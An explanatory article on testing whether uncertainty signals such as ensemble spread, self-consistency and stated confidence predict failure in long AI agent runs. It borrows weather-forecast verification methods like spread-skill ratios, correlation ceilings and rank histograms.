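# Testing whether uncertainty signals predict failure in long AI agent runs

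## Agent runs, uncertainty signals and the forecaster's question

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text) that uses tools such as a search engine, a code editor or a booking database. It takes an action, receives the result, and chooses its next action based on everything so far. A *run*, which papers often call a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. A *step* is one action and its result. The *outcome* is the finished run's grade, usually success or failure. Uncertainty quantification for agents means trying to predict that outcome from signs in the agent's behaviour, preferably before the run ends.

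Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, collected 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and found almost no work on agents before 2024, then rapid growth through 2025 and into 2026. The older methods were developed for single questions with single answers, whereas in an agent run a wrong answer becomes the starting point for the next step.

### How an early mistake reaches the result

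In an invented software task, customers of an online shop complain that orders with a gift card get the discount twice. An agent receives the complaint, the shop's code and the instruction to fix the bug. At step 1 it reads the complaint. At step 2 it searches the code for "discount" and finds two candidates: the checkout module, which works out what to charge, and the invoice module, which prints the amount. At step 3 it opens the invoice module, finds a subtraction that looks suspicious, and wrongly settles on it as the cause. The invoice module only prints an amount that the checkout module has already got wrong.

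In steps 4 to 9, the agent neatly rewrites the invoice code. In step 10, it adds a test that checks whether a gift-card invoice has one discount, and the test passes. In step 11, it runs the shop's older tests, which also pass, but none of them covers gift cards. In step 12, it submits the fix with a confident summary. The grader then places an order with a gift card, and the shop still charges the wrong amount, so the run fails.

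Eleven of the twelve steps were competent, and a reviewer who saw any one of those eleven alone would probably have approved it. The test at step 10 made matters worse because the agent wrote it under the same misreading the test was supposed to catch. According to Lin and colleagues, agents generally make mistakes "early, confidently, and irreversibly", and each later step builds on the agent's own earlier output. A confidence score for the final answer therefore comes too late to be much use. They instead want an estimate at a *checkpoint*, a point during the run when someone predicts the outcome from what has happened so far.

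An agent can be uncertain early in a run and still succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of an agent that books flights. The agent starts without the traveller's dates, budget or layover preferences, but it resolves most of this uncertainty before it buys anything, by asking questions and querying the database. The shop agent, by contrast, became certain too soon, at step 2, when it had two candidates to choose from.

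### The compounding sum

A short calculation explains why people worry about long runs in particular. Suppose each step goes right with probability 0.99. The chance that 100 steps all go right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so an agent that is 99% reliable at each step would finish about 37% of its 100-step runs without a mistake. The chance drops below one half at step 69. Raising the reliability of a step to 99.9% lifts the figure for 100 steps to about 90%.

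The calculation assumes that steps are independent, so the chance of a slip at each step is the same whatever happened before. Real steps depend on one another, which can raise or lower the true figure. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are never repaired, so one bad step makes the whole run fail. Lin and colleagues call this the absorbing-failure convention and note that it doesn't hold for agents that retry a failed tool call or change their plan. If the agent catches and fixes half of its slips, the figure for 100 steps rises from 37% to about 61%. If it fixes nine in ten, the figure rises to about 90%. The shop agent would have had a chance to go back if it had placed one trial order at step 11. The calculation is therefore a good reason to care about the length of a run, but it is a poor forecast for any actual agent.

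AI agents now routinely work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But agents often fail even on shorter tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents independently complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks.

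The distribution of failures across tasks also fits badly with the idea that agents fail through random slips. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, breaks down the results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If each run were a fair coin toss, all six would end the same way on only about 3% of tasks, rather than two thirds. The outcome therefore seems to depend more on the pairing of agent and task than on bad luck during the run. This matters for any warning that relies on comparing repeated runs. On a task that the agent always fails, the comparison would reveal a problem if the six runs failed in different ways, but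 not if they all failed in the same way.

### Three signals that rely on repetition

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts or runs for the same case that differ by chance, by starting conditions or by model. Its *spread* is how much the members differ, which the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Ensemble spread* defines as the average difference between the individual forecasts and their mean. If three weather apps forecast Saturday's high as 19, 20 and 21 degrees, the mean is 20 and the spread is two thirds of a degree. If they forecast 14, 20 and 26, the mean is still 20 but the spread is 4 degrees. For the shop bug, one could ask several different models which module holds the fault and count how many name each.

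*Self-consistency* is the degree to which repeated runs on one task agree in answer, actions or result. If you add up a long column of figures five times by hand, you trust the total more when four of the sums agree than when all five differ. For the shop bug, measuring self-consistency means running the agent five complete times from the beginning and comparing the five fixes.

*Resampling divergence* is the distance between runs that restart from the same point, measured on their later actions or results. The more the runs differ, the more was still undecided at that point. For example, suppose the shop agent is restarted five times from the end of step 2. If three restarts open the checkout module and two open the invoice module, the runs have diverged at the step that decides the outcome. Five complete runs from the beginning might contain the same disagreement, but someone would have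 to search for the step where it started.

*Stated confidence* is the probability of success that an agent reports when asked. Oh and colleagues compare it with measuring consistency across repeated generations. Stated confidence takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, but it has little theory behind it. Consistency has a stronger theoretical basis but takes a lot of computation. Other methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. The model already computes these when it generates text, but most leading models do not consistently provide them.

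### Why a warning needs a test

The case for all three signals starts from the fact that if a task has one right answer and two runs give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement does not prove that the runs are right, because all five restarts may open the invoice module after the same model misreads the same complaint in the same way. Disagreement can also be harmless, as when two runs repair the checkout with different but equally good code. A signal can therefore err in both directions, and finding out how often requires recording it on many runs and comparing it with their outcomes.

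Without such a record, a warning may do harm. False alarms halt good runs and waste reviewers' time. A false all-clear is arguably worse, because people stop checking. Plausible signals sometimes predict poorly. In experiments on four models, Lin and colleagues found that the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a predictor that used only the step number.

Meteorologists faced the same problem decades earlier. In the early 1960s Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from a printout that rounded the machine's six decimal places to three. The second simulation followed the first for a while, then diverged completely. Since no one can measure the atmosphere exactly, a single forecast can't show how far such small errors will grow on a given day. Meteorologists addressed this by running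 the model many times from slightly different starting conditions and looking at how widely the results spread. This required a lot of computing, and the American weather service and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts didn't begin running these ensembles routinely until 1992.

An ensemble gives a forecaster a better average and a spread. The American Meteorological Society notes that forecasters often use the spread to predict the size of the error. They can check whether this is justified by comparing their forecasts with the weather that follows. A *spread-skill test* checks whether cases with larger spread also have larger errors, and by the expected amount. For agents, the corresponding question is whether runs whose restarts scatter fail more often than runs whose restarts stay together, and by how much.

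### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC on ten runs

Most agent runs either succeed or fail, and for outcomes like these, two properties of a signal matter. *Calibration*, which forecasters call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 70% of the runs given a 70% chance of success should succeed. *Discrimination* is how well the signal's ranking of runs separates failures from successes.

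Here are ten invented runs, six successes and four failures, with three invented signals. Each entry is a predicted probability of success.

| Run | Outcome | Flat signal | Inflated signal | Two-level signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | success | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | success | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 4 | success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 5 | success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
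| 6 | success | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 7 | failure | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 8 | failure | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 9 | failure | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 10 | failure | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

The flat signal is perfectly calibrated because it gives every run a 60% chance of success, and 60% of the runs succeed. But it is useless for deciding which run to stop. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any predictor that always gives the average success rate.

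The inflated signal shows the opposite pattern. Its average of about 0.96 implies that fewer than one run in twenty should fail, but four in ten did. Yet every success ranks above every failure, and a rule that halts any run with a signal below 0.95 would have caught all four failures without halting any successful runs.

With the two-level signal, four of the five runs at 0.80 succeeded, as did two of the five at 0.40. The signal is therefore exactly calibrated on these runs, and it ranks successful runs above failed ones more often than the reverse.

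AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random success above a random failure. Here, the six successes and four failures form 24 pairs. Each pair scores 1 if the success has the higher value, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average score. The flat signal ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The inflated signal ranks the success higher in all 24 pairs and gets 1. The two-level signal ranks the success higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and ranks it lower in 2, so its AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. A value below 0.5 means that the signal tends to rank failures above successes.

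The inflated signal is easier to fix than the flat one. With enough graded runs, an analyst can learn that 0.94 on the inflated signal indicates a high risk of failure, and relabel the scale accordingly. Relabelling keeps the runs in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. It can't fix the flat signal, which doesn't rank the runs at all. But anyone who needs an accurate probability to decide between stopping a run and risking a failure will make bad decisions with the inflated signal until its scale is relabelled.

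Spread and resampling divergence are distances, not probabilities. An analyst can compute their AUROC by reversing the scale so that a small distance counts as a prediction of success, but must convert the distances into probabilities or expected errors before assessing calibration.

Uncertainty signals have so far predicted failure less well than one would like. Oh and colleagues ran a pilot on τ²-bench, a benchmark on which an agent handles customer-service requests, with two now-dated models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. They tested two measures based on word probabilities, plus stated confidence, on retail and telecom tasks. The twelve AUROC values ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The highest was for stated confidence with GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks, the only pairing of model and domain in which the signals had statistically significant correlations with the outcome. With Kimi-K2.5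 on retail tasks, both probability measures did slightly worse than chance.

The pilot did not include agreement across repeated runs, which Oh and colleagues consider infeasible for long tasks because of its cost. That may well be true for an agent at work, but METR already launches six runs per task to measure time horizons, so evaluators can compare those existing runs.

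## How forecasters test whether spread predicts error

A weather service that runs an ensemble every day soon has thousands of past forecasts, each with a known spread and a known error. Forecasters can use these to test whether the spread is the right size on average, and whether it is larger on days when the error is larger. The spread can serve as a warning only if it passes the second test, but forecasters usually begin with the first because theory gives an exact number to compare with.

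### The spread-error equality

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members, $x_1$ to $x_M$, with mean $\bar{x}$, and the value that actually occurs is $y$. The ensemble variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2,$$

and the squared error of the ensemble mean is $e^2 = (\bar{x}-y)^2$. The previous section measured spread as an average distance from the mean. Squares are less intuitive, but they obey an exact rule. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, brings the spread back into degrees. Three apps that forecast 14, 20 and 26 degrees have a variance of 36 and a standard deviation of 6. If Saturday then reaches 23 degrees, the squared error is 9.

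In a perfect ensemble, the truth is *exchangeable* with the members, meaning that no statistical analysis could pick it out if it were shuffled in among them. Let $D$ be the average squared difference between two members. By exchangeability, the squared difference between the truth and a member also averages $D$. The result then follows from two steps of arithmetic.

The first is that an ensemble's variance is always half the average squared gap between pairs of its members. For the three apps, the squared gaps are 36, 36 and 144. Their average is 72, and half of that is 36. Over many forecasts, the expected variance is therefore $D/2$.

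The second holds for any set of numbers:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-y)^2 = e^2 + \frac{M-1}{M}\,s^2.$$

With the apps, the squared gaps to the truth are 81, 9 and 9, which average 33. On the right-hand side, 9 plus two thirds of 36 is also 33. Averaged over many forecasts, the left-hand side becomes $D$, which is twice the expected variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = \left(2-\frac{M-1}{M}\right)\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}[s^2].$$

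The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution or independent members. The factor $(M+1)/M$ accounts for the extra error that comes from the mean of a small ensemble being a noisy estimate. It adds 2% for 50 members but 20% for five, so a comparison of five runs has to include it.

### The spread-skill ratio

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, turn the equality into a score. GenCast is a Google DeepMind system that produces ensembles of global forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For each weather variable and each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), they compute

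$$\text{spread-skill ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\times\frac{\sqrt{\text{average ensemble variance}}}{\sqrt{\text{average squared error of the ensemble mean}}}.$$

The name is slightly confusing because the "skill" in the denominator is an error, so a larger value is worse. A perfect ensemble has a ratio of about 1. A ratio above 1 suggests that the members are spread too widely relative to the errors, so the forecast is underconfident. Below 1, the members are too close together and the forecast is overconfident.

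In tests on 2019 weather, the ratio for GenCast's 50-member ensemble was usually close to 1. Price and colleagues also built an ensemble from GraphCast, an earlier system that gives a single forecast, by running it repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. That ensemble's ratio was consistently below 1, even though they had added extra perturbations to increase its spread.

Without the correction for ensemble size, a perfect five-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.91 and look overconfident. Averaging standard deviations instead of variances also understates the spread. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) describes this as a common mistake. If the variance is 1 one day and 36 the next, the average variance is 18.5 and its square root is 4.3, but the average standard deviation is only 3.5.

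The third is bias. Suppose a large ensemble has the right standard deviation, 2 degrees, but is 1.5 degrees too warm on average. Its average squared error is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, so its typical error is 2.5 degrees and its ratio of spread to error is 0.8. Widening the ensemble would bring the ratio up to 1, but the forecasts would still be 1.5 degrees too warm on average.

A good ratio is also weak evidence that particular probabilities are right. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested GenCast and two other leading systems on temperature and rainfall from 2022 to 2024. They counted how often the true value fell within the range that should contain it 90% of the time. The ranges were mostly too narrow, and they were less reliable for extreme weather than for weather overall.

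### Right on average, wrong case by case

Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, call the average property marginal reliability and the case-by-case property conditional reliability. An ensemble can have marginal reliability without conditional reliability. For example, if a forecaster gave every forecast the same spread, equal to the typical size of past errors, the ratio would be 1, but the spread would be as useless as a warning as the flat signal in the previous section.

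A perfect ensemble can even have larger errors on average when its spread is smaller. Let two coin flips be the ensemble and a third flip the truth, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The ensemble is perfect because all three flips are exchangeable. Half the time the two members differ, so their sample variance is ½, their mean is ½, and the squared error is ¼ whatever the third flip is. The other half of the time they agree, so their variance is 0 and their mean is either right or wrong by 1, which gives an average squared error of ½.

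Over all cases, the variance averages ¼ and the squared error averages ⅜, which matches the 3/2 ratio the formula requires for two members. Yet the average squared error is twice as large when the members agree as when they differ. The third coin is equally unpredictable every time, so the variation in spread is pure sampling noise. Anyone who used agreement between the members as a sign of safety would do worse than someone who ignored it.

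### The ceiling on the correlation

The obvious way to test the case-by-case property is to correlate the spread with the absolute error across many forecasts. Forecasters did this for years, with disappointing results. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, list more than a dozen such studies, on topics ranging from cyclone tracks to rainfall, and report that the correlation generally stays below 0.6 or 0.7. These results are weaker evidence against ensembles than they seem, because even a perfect ensemble would not reach a correlation of 1.

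Spread predicts the typical size of the error, but each forecast has only one actual error. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Spread skill correlation* gives this as the reason the correlation may be low even in a perfect model. Suppose errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 4 degrees on unsettled days, and the ensemble's spread matches those values exactly. The forecast will still land within 1 degree of the truth on about 20% of the unsettled days. If you pick one day of each kind at random, the calm day will have the larger error about 16% of the time.

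Houtekamer worked out the resulting limit in 1993. His model treats the ensemble as perfect and very large, so that its standard deviation $\sigma$ is exactly the standard deviation of the error. The absolute error on a given day is then $\sigma|Z|$, where $Z$ is a random draw from a standard bell curve, independent of $\sigma$. The average of $|Z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and the average of $Z^2$ is 1. The covariance of spread and absolute error is therefore

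$$\mathrm{Cov}(\sigma,\sigma|Z|) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\mathrm{Var}(\sigma),$$

and the variance of the absolute error is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]-\tfrac{2}{\pi}(\mathbb{E}[\sigma])^2$. A squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, so

$$r^2 = \frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]-\tfrac{2}{\pi}(\mathbb{E}[\sigma])^2} = \frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}(1-g)}{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}g},\qquad g=\frac{(\mathbb{E}[\sigma])^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

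The quantity $g$ measures how steady the spread is. It equals 1 if every forecast has the same spread, and it falls towards 0 as the spread varies more. Houtekamer assumed that the logarithm of the spread follows a bell curve with standard deviation $b$. In that case $g = \exp(-b^2)$, and

$$r^2 = \frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\left(1-e^{-b^2}\right)}{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}e^{-b^2}}.$$

| $b$ | About two thirds of forecasts have a spread between | Highest possible correlation |
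|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 and 1.28 times the median | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 and 1.65 times the median | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.37 and 2.72 times the median | 0.72 |
| no limit | any range | 0.80 |

Even if the spread varied without limit, the correlation could only approach $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Grimit and Mass put $b$ between 0.3 and 0.5 for real weather ensembles, which gives maximum correlations of about 0.36 to 0.53. A correlation is nearly impossible to interpret without $b$, since 0.4 is three quarters of the maximum if $b$ is 0.5 but little more than half of it if $b$ is 1.

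The ceiling also depends on which measures of spread and error are paired. *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, by Hopson, Weiss and Webster, compares two pairs. The limit is 0.80 for the standard deviation and the absolute error, but only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, for the variance and the squared error. With $b$ at 0.5, the same perfect ensemble would score 0.53 on the first pair and 0.49 on the second.

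Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, drew three conclusions from statistical reasoning of this kind:

- Even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and skill.
- The correlation should be larger where the spread varies more from day to day.
- Spread is likely to be most useful as a predictor when it is extreme, meaning much larger or much smaller than usual for the place.

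They then examined the American weather service's operational ensembles and found that the strength of the relationship varied by region, along with the variability of the spread. They also discuss a practical drawback of their third conclusion, which is that a forecaster needs a long record from a location to say what counts as an extreme spread there.

NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* reports results from a simplified model of the atmosphere run over 21 winters, because two winters of forecasts weren't enough to explain why the spread varied where it did. In three-day forecasts, the spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic. The paper's map shades areas where $b$, which measures how much the spread varies, is above 0.28. At 0.28, the correlation between spread and error can reach only about 0.34.

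The correlation also fades at long lead times, as Barker found in *The relationship between spread and forecast error in extended-range forecasts* (1991), assuming a perfect model. This may be because the starting conditions matter less as a forecast reaches further ahead, and the members drift apart until they cover the normal range for the season. Every ensemble then has roughly the same spread, so $b$ shrinks and, by Houtekamer's formula, the ceiling on the correlation falls.

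Hopson and colleagues found this decline in European Centre rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra river basin. They estimated the ceiling without a formula, by picking one ensemble member at random and treating it as the truth. This perfect-model correlation between spread and error fell from 0.68 one day ahead to 0.49 ten days ahead. When they measured error against the rain that actually fell, the correlation was lower but hardly changed, at 0.33 for one day and 0.36 for ten.

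### Sorting forecasts by spread

The low ceiling comes from comparing spread with single errors, so forecasters now usually compare spread with average errors. To make a binned spread-error plot, an analyst sorts all the forecasts by ensemble variance and divides them into groups of equal size (Spaeth and Roberts use six). For each group, the analyst plots the average squared error, multiplied by $M/(M+1)$, against the average variance. The points for a perfect ensemble lie on the diagonal if it has many members, but form a flatter line if it has few, an effect called slope attenuation.

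Here are three invented ensembles, each with its forecasts grouped into four bins. All three have the same variances, and the squared errors include the correction for ensemble size.

| Bin | Average variance | Squared error, ensemble A | Squared error, ensemble B | Squared error, ensemble C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
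| All | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Ensemble A is reliable both on average and case by case. Ensemble B has a perfect spread-skill ratio of 1, but its spread does not predict error, which is the same in every bin. Ensemble C is unreliable on average, with a ratio of 0.71, but its spread predicts well which forecasts will go wrong. Doubling its variances would make it as good as A. A user who checked only the ratio would keep B and reject C.

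Binning removes the ceiling because random variation in individual errors averages out within each group. For the Brahmaputra forecasts, Hopson and colleagues found that the binned correlation for a perfect model peaked near 1 at every lead time. But a high binned correlation doesn't make individual errors easier to predict. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) argues that a forecast of the error should itself be a probability distribution, because errors at a given spread vary so much.

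Grimit and Mass measured how much knowing the spread improves such a forecast. They simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble, with $b$ at 0.5, and sorted them into ten bins by variance. They predicted each forecast's error from the past errors in its bin, then compared that prediction with one based on all past errors. Sorting improved the score by only 3%, and most of the gain came from the bins with the smallest and largest spreads. In the middle bins the spread added almost nothing, as Whitaker and Loughe's third conclusion implies.

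The result changed when Grimit and Mass scored each forecast as a hit or a miss. They divided the possible values into ten equally likely ranges and tried to predict whether the truth would fall in the range containing the most ensemble members. Sorting forecasts by variance improved these predictions by 2.5% over always giving the average success rate. Sorting by the share of members in that range improved them by 10%. The number of members that agree is therefore a better signal than how far apart they are when all that matters is whether a forecast is right or wrong. Grimit and Mass warn that the share works less well in small ensembles, where it can take only a few values.

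In *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014), Hopson replaces the single correlation with two questions. The first is whether the spread varies enough from case to case to justify running an ensemble. The steadiness $g$ helps to answer this. If $g$ is close to 1, a fixed estimate of the error from past forecasts will do nearly as well with far less computation. If the spread does vary enough, the second question is whether the expected error varies with it. To answer this, Hopson compares the observed correlation with its ceiling.

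On the Brahmaputra figures, the one-day forecasts achieved 0.33 of a possible 0.68, or 49%, and the ten-day forecasts achieved 0.36 of a possible 0.49, or 73%. By this measure, the spread came closer to the best it could do at predicting error as the lead time grew, but using it became less worthwhile because it varied less. Hopson found a similar trade-off in statistical correction, which could make the spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's but removed some of the information in its variation.

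Even if the answers to both questions are good, the ensemble may not be worth running, because a method that needs less computation may predict the error equally well. Hopson, Weiss and Webster used a statistical model to estimate the likely error from the amount of rain in the forecast. In their binned test, the model did slightly better than the European Centre's ensemble at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones.

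### Rank histograms

Another check directly tests whether the truth behaves like one more member. For each forecast, the analyst sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the truth falls among them. With four members, there are five possible places, from below the lowest to above the highest. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, it should land in each place 20% of the time over many forecasts, so a chart of the counts, called a rank histogram, should be flat.

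The histogram's shape suggests what is wrong with the ensemble. If the members are too close together, the truth often falls outside all of them and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too spread out, the truth usually falls near the middle and the histogram has a hump. A slope suggests bias. Price and colleagues found mostly flat histograms for GenCast and U-shaped ones for the GraphCast ensemble, which agrees with the spread-skill ratios.

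A flat rank histogram doesn't prove that forecasts are reliable, as Hamill warned in 2001 in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, describe one of his examples, which mixes three kinds of forecast. One kind is too high, one is too low, and one has too much spread. The truth falls too often at the ends of the histogram for the first two and too often in the middle for the third, so the combined histogram is flat. Separate histograms for different kinds of forecast can reveal these faults, and Hopson and colleagues suggest making one for each spread bin.

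### How an unreliable ensemble can pass both tests

Forecasting centres still often tune their ensembles using the spread-error equality alone. Dirkson and Buehner, of Canada's environment ministry, show that an unreliable ensemble can both satisfy the equality and have a flat rank histogram, even if it has no bias on average.

This is possible because the proof of the equality uses only one consequence of exchangeability, namely that the truth lies as far from a member, on average, as the members lie from each other. An ensemble can meet that condition and still be wrong in other ways.

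One of their simulations has 50 members and 100,000 forecasts. Think of the values as temperatures in degrees above or below normal. Over the whole set, the truth has a variance of 1 and each member has a variance of 4, so the forecasts swing twice as far from normal as the real weather does. The covariance between two members is 3.3, and the covariance between a member and the truth is 1.8. The average squared gap between two members is then

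$$4+4-2\times 3.3 = 1.4,$$

and the average squared gap between a member and the truth is

$$4+1-2\times 1.8 = 1.4.$$

The gaps match, so the equality holds. But when the ensemble mean is 3 degrees above normal, these covariances imply that the truth will average only about 1.6 degrees above normal. The mean is then off by about 1.4 degrees, although the standard deviation of the members is only 0.84. When the ensemble mean is close to normal, the truth typically lies within about 0.15 degrees of it, so the same standard deviation is far too large. The forecasts are overconfident on unusual days and underconfident on ordinary ones, and these errors cancel in the average.

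The shifts in rank cancel out in the same way. The truth falls among the coolest members on unusually warm days, among the warmest on unusually cold days, and near the middle on ordinary days. A rank depends only on the gaps between values. If all the values follow bell curves, these gaps have exactly the same distribution in this ensemble as in a reliable one, so the histogram is flat.

Dirkson and Buehner derive a general formula for what the equality measures:

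$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M+1}{M}s^2-e^2\right] = -(\Delta\mu)^2+\Delta\sigma^2-2\Delta\Sigma.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the average of the members minus the average of the truth, and $\Delta\sigma^2$ is the variance of a member over all cases minus the variance of the truth. $\Delta\Sigma$ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. Exchangeability requires all three to be zero, but the equality requires only that their terms cancel. In the simulation, the second term is 3 and the third is −2 × 1.5 = −3, so they cancel.

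Something similar happens in real forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day forecasts of the temperature about 750 metres up, made by Canada's 20-member operational ensemble over two summer months. Over the southeastern United States, the members usually varied considerably more than the real temperatures did. After Dirkson and Buehner removed the average bias, spread still matched error and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble overestimated the probability of temperatures in the top 5% of the normal range.

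A failed test can mislead as badly as a passed one. In another simulation, the members again swing twice as far as the truth, but the correlation between two members is the same as between a member and the truth, at 0.9. The ensemble variance is 0.4 and the average squared error is about 1.0. Forecasters would usually conclude that the ensemble has too little spread and add random noise to the members until the variance matches the squared error. The right remedy is to halve every member's departure from normal, which lowers the variance to 0.1 and the squared error to about 0.1. Adding noise would have satisfied the test but left the squared error ten times as large as necessary.

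To prevent faults from cancelling, Dirkson and Buehner propose reporting three statistics separately:

- **Mean bias:** the average of the members minus the average of the truth.
- **Variance bias:** the variance of the members over all cases minus the variance of the truth over the same cases.
- **Predictability bias:** the correlation between pairs of members minus the correlation between members and the truth.

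The mean bias, variance bias and predictability bias should all be close to zero. The first simulation has no mean bias, but its variance bias is 3. Its predictability bias is about −0.07 because the members correlate at 0.83 with each other and 0.90 with the truth. In the second simulation, only the variance bias differs from zero, so the remedy is to correct the variance.

These three statistics don't show whether spread can identify which forecasts to distrust. In the bell-curve model behind the simulations, the true uncertainty is the same for every forecast, so a perfectly reliable ensemble would score zero on all three even though its spread couldn't distinguish one forecast from another. To test whether it can, forecasters also need a binned plot.

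## Choosing which error to predict, and when

The weather tests left little doubt about what the error was, but an analyst testing an agent has to choose what to count as the error. They could treat the shop agent's run as a failure, one of several attempts at the same bug, a partly finished repair, or a run that went wrong at step 3. The analyst must also decide how far into the run to make the prediction.

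### Four possible targets

The simplest target is the outcome of a single run. It needs only the grade a benchmark already gives, and it suits someone who has to decide whether to stop a run in progress. But a single outcome is partly luck, which limits how well any signal can score. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 20% chance on the other half. A signal that gave exactly these probabilities would still have an AUROC of only 0.80.

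Averaging over repeated runs removes much of the luck. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and take the share of successes as the agent's success rate on that task. This target helps someone decide whether to give the agent such a task. It can't show which of two runs on the same task is going wrong, because both have the same success rate. The estimate is also rough unless there are many runs. If the true rate is 50%, eight runs give a standard error of 18 percentage points.

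A graded partial score gives credit for the parts of a task that the agent completed. *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, checks an average of 27 items per task in the final state of the machine. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives the reason: pass/fail grading assigns the same score to an agent that gets nowhere and one that does most of the work but misses a final check. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long tasks, uses a weighted average of subtask scores,

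$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the score on subtask $k$, between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is its weight. A task counts as solved if $R$ reaches a set threshold.

The score depends on the choice of items and weights. For the shop bug, a grader might check that the shop charges the right amount, that the invoice shows one discount, and that the older tests still pass. The failed run meets the last two conditions, so it scores 0.67 with equal weights, or 0.5 if the charge counts double. It gets credit for the invoice even though the invoice no longer matches what the customer paid. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) notes that benchmark designers generally write the items along with the benchmark, so an analyst with other tasks may have to write them from scratch.

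Despite these problems, a graded score stays closest to the forecasters' test. It is a number, like a temperature, so the ensemble mean, the variance and the squared error all keep their meaning. Its spread can also vary while its mean stays the same. Four runs that each score 0.5 have a variance of 0, while four that score 0, 0, 1 and 1 have the same mean and a variance of ⅓. With pass/fail outcomes, the success rate determines the spread. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate. This is 0.64 both for an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten and for one that fails nine times out of ten.

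Even with a graded score, the analyst has to choose what counts as the truth. If the truth is the score of another run by the same agent, that run is exchangeable with the others by construction, so the spread-error equality holds automatically and the test shows only how variable the agent is. To test whether spread predicts failure, the analyst should measure error as the shortfall from full marks. Full marks may not resemble another member of the ensemble, so the equality can fail.

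The fourth target is the first wrong step, because knowing it would help a developer decide where to intervene. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail. A method's step accuracy is how often it identifies exactly that step. For the shop agent, the mistake step is step 3, when the agent settled on the invoice module.

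People often disagree about which step caused a run to fail. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators working independently reached an agreement score of 0.64 on the failing step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AI judges disagree too. *ReCast* (2026) asked three leading models to find the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, and 384 needed manual review.

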